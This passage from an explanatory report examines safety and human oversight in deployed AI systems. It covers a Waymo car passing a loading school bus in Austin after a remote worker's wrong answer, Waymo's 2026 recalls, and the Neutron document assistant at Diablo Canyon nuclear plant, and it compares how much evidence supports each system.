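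A Waymo car without passengers met a school bus in Austin at 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents. The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, but one bus stop can't show how often human drivers do this.

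In this case the software stopped and requested human help, as a cautious system should when uncertain. The handover failed because one wrong answer was enough to release the car. Waymo notes that an independent audit found its remote assistance in line with industry practice, but such an audit doesn't measure how often the workers answer correctly. A safer design would let a single remote worker keep the car stopped but never overrule signs of a loading bus alone. Cars would then sometimes block a lane for longer than necessary.

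Koopman argues in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the software repair was also incomplete. In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the recall had worked, because most of the reported violations happened after the update. Waymo replied that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March, according to the Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

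### Floods, freeways and police officers

Other recalls in 2026 followed a similar pattern, in which the cars met a situation that temporarily changed the normal rules of the road.

| Recall | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| May, 3,791 vehicles | An empty car drove into a flooded section of a 40 mph road | Tighter weather limits and map changes on the same day |
| June, 3,871 vehicles | Cars entered closed freeway construction zones at least 13 times | No freeway driving until a fix was ready |
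| November, closed freeway lanes | Cars could enter a closed lane and keep driving in it | US freeway driving halted, fix still in development |
| November, manual traffic control | A car followed an officer's directions, the officer was then briefly hidden from view, and a collision followed | Software update completed on 6 November |

The first two come from Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) and Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026). The November recalls come from The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. California's regulator had barred the cars from the state's freeways a few days earlier because they kept entering active construction zones.

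These recalls show that when a fleet shares software, a defect can affect every vehicle, but the operator can also respond across the whole fleet at once. Regulators estimated that the flooding defect was present in all 3,791 vehicles because they ran the same software. The shared software also let Waymo restrict every car on the day of the incident, whereas a lesson learned by one human driver doesn't automatically reach others.

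The recalls are consistent with the low injury rates, since only one of the four, the manual traffic recall, followed a collision, and the injury comparison excludes freeways. But they show that a system with a low average injury rate can still fail repeatedly in particular situations. One of these failures would put children at a bus stop at risk, while passengers elsewhere benefit from the system.

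Waymo follows most of the methodology's steps, including a safety case, city-by-city release and a fallback that can stop the car. The requirements step failed when nobody ranked the school bus rule above the rule on blocking. The human step failed in the remote worker's answer. The testing step apparently failed twice, since the tests missed the original fault and then missed that the repair was incomplete.

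### The document assistant at Diablo Canyon

Nuclear plants keep many maintenance records, design changes and procedures. Workers may have to search millions of documents by hand, according to an NS Energy article that promotes document-management software. Staff at Diablo Canyon now use a tool called Neutron for such searches. KCBX's *PG&E reports on Diablo Canyon's future to an independent safety committee* (2026) says that regular use began in August 2025. A press release from PG&E, the plant's owner, had described the planned deployment as the first on-site use of generative AI at a US nuclear plant.

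Richard McWhorter, a consultant to the independent safety committee that watches over the plant, saw a demonstration in December 2025. He told the committee that people still make the decisions and check that Neutron's information is correct. He found no significant safety concern in the plans, but he advised the committee to review them often because the technology could affect the plant's safety.

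Neutron only searches and summarizes, so its makers can skip much of the work that a driverless car requires. It doesn't operate valves or pumps, so they needn't prove that it always leaves the reactor in a recoverable state, and a slow answer is only an inconvenience. If it breaks down, staff can go back to searching by hand. A wrong answer can cause harm only if a worker acts on it and the plant's other checks fail to stop the mistake. Limiting the tool this way also fits the advice of CISA and its partner agencies that language models should not make safety decisions in such plants.

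The remaining risk is that a worker relies on a wrong summary. In a hypothetical example, a technician asks how to isolate a pump before a repair. The tool finds the right nine-step procedure, but its summary omits the step that checks a second valve is closed. The other eight steps match the source, so a technician who compares each of them with it will find nothing wrong. The technician can notice the omission only by opening the procedure and working from it. An outdated revision is just as hard to notice, because the summary will agree with the old document.

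This risk depends on how well people check the summaries. Suppose staff ask 200 questions a day and 1 summary in 100 is wrong in a way that matters. If staff catch nine in ten of those errors, somebody acts on a wrong summary every five days on average. If they catch only half, it happens every day. A plant can reduce the risk by requiring staff to work only from the current approved document, never from a summary. Conventional software can support this rule by refusing to retrieve superseded revisions and by linking every answer to its source page.

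Diablo Canyon's approach is strong on requirements because its main safeguard is the narrow task it gives Neutron, and the public safety committee provides some outside review. The published accounts do not report Neutron's error rate or how often staff check its answers, and they describe no monitoring. The lack of a reported accident is weak evidence of Neutron's reliability, since the plant's other protections should prevent most accidents even without it.

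Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes an IEEE Spectrum report that nearly all 94 US reactors have been offered AI for their operations this year, and that most have accepted. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) reports that Atomic Canyon developed one such product, a virtual assistant called NIVA, with industry organisations and launched it in August. If many plants rely on one assistant, a systematic error in its summaries could reach all of them, much as a software fault reaches every Waymo car.

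### Comparing the three

| | AI Consult | Waymo | Diablo Canyon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence of the model | Comments on decisions that a clinician makes | Helps to drive the car, with occasional remote advice | Finds and summarises documents |
| Fallback | The clinician continues without the tool | The car stops, which can obstruct others | Staff search the documents themselves |
| Speed of feedback | Seconds for an alert, days or months for the patient's health | Immediate for a crash, often slower for a broken traffic rule | Possibly months, if an error surfaces at the next inspection |
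| Evidence | One randomised trial and one earlier study | 271 million miles and an independent analysis | Descriptions of use, no outcome figures |

If the AI fails, the clinics and the nuclear plant fall back on people who can do the work themselves, but this fallback can weaken with time. Robert Korom of Penda told TIME that the company probably wouldn't want its clinicians to be completely without the tool. Some clinicians seem to have learned from it, since the share of visits that began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35% during the 2025 study. Agweyu and colleagues warn that long reliance could instead erode their skills. If it does, the tool's influence grows even though its design hasn't changed. Penda could test for this by switching the alerts off for short periods and comparing the notes clinicians write with and without them.

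Feedback is fastest where sensors record the harm. A car's sensors readily detect a crash, but nothing prompts a car to record a fault when it wrongly decides it may pass a school bus. Finding such errors can depend heavily on people outside the company, and the public learned of the school bus cases from a media report and the school district. Waymo now has a specific behaviour to look for in its logs. The nuclear plant has no equivalent signal of search errors unless it regularly asks engineers to repeat a sample of searches by hand.

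The strength of the evidence depends less on the number of patients or miles than on how many bad outcomes would normally occur and how much the system changes that number. Waymo's comparison is not randomised, but the gap between 3 serious crashes and 58 is too large for most plausible biases to explain. Penda's randomised trial is better at separating the tool's effect from other causes, but it compared 102 treatment failures with 94, so it could not show whether the tool had a small benefit.

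Less evidence is acceptable at Diablo Canyon as long as Neutron stays a search tool and staff actually check its answers. Both conditions are easy to test. If engineers asked Neutron 300 questions they had already answered by hand, and every summary was correct and complete, they could claim an error rate of at most 1%. Planting a few wrong summaries in a training exercise would show how many the staff catch.
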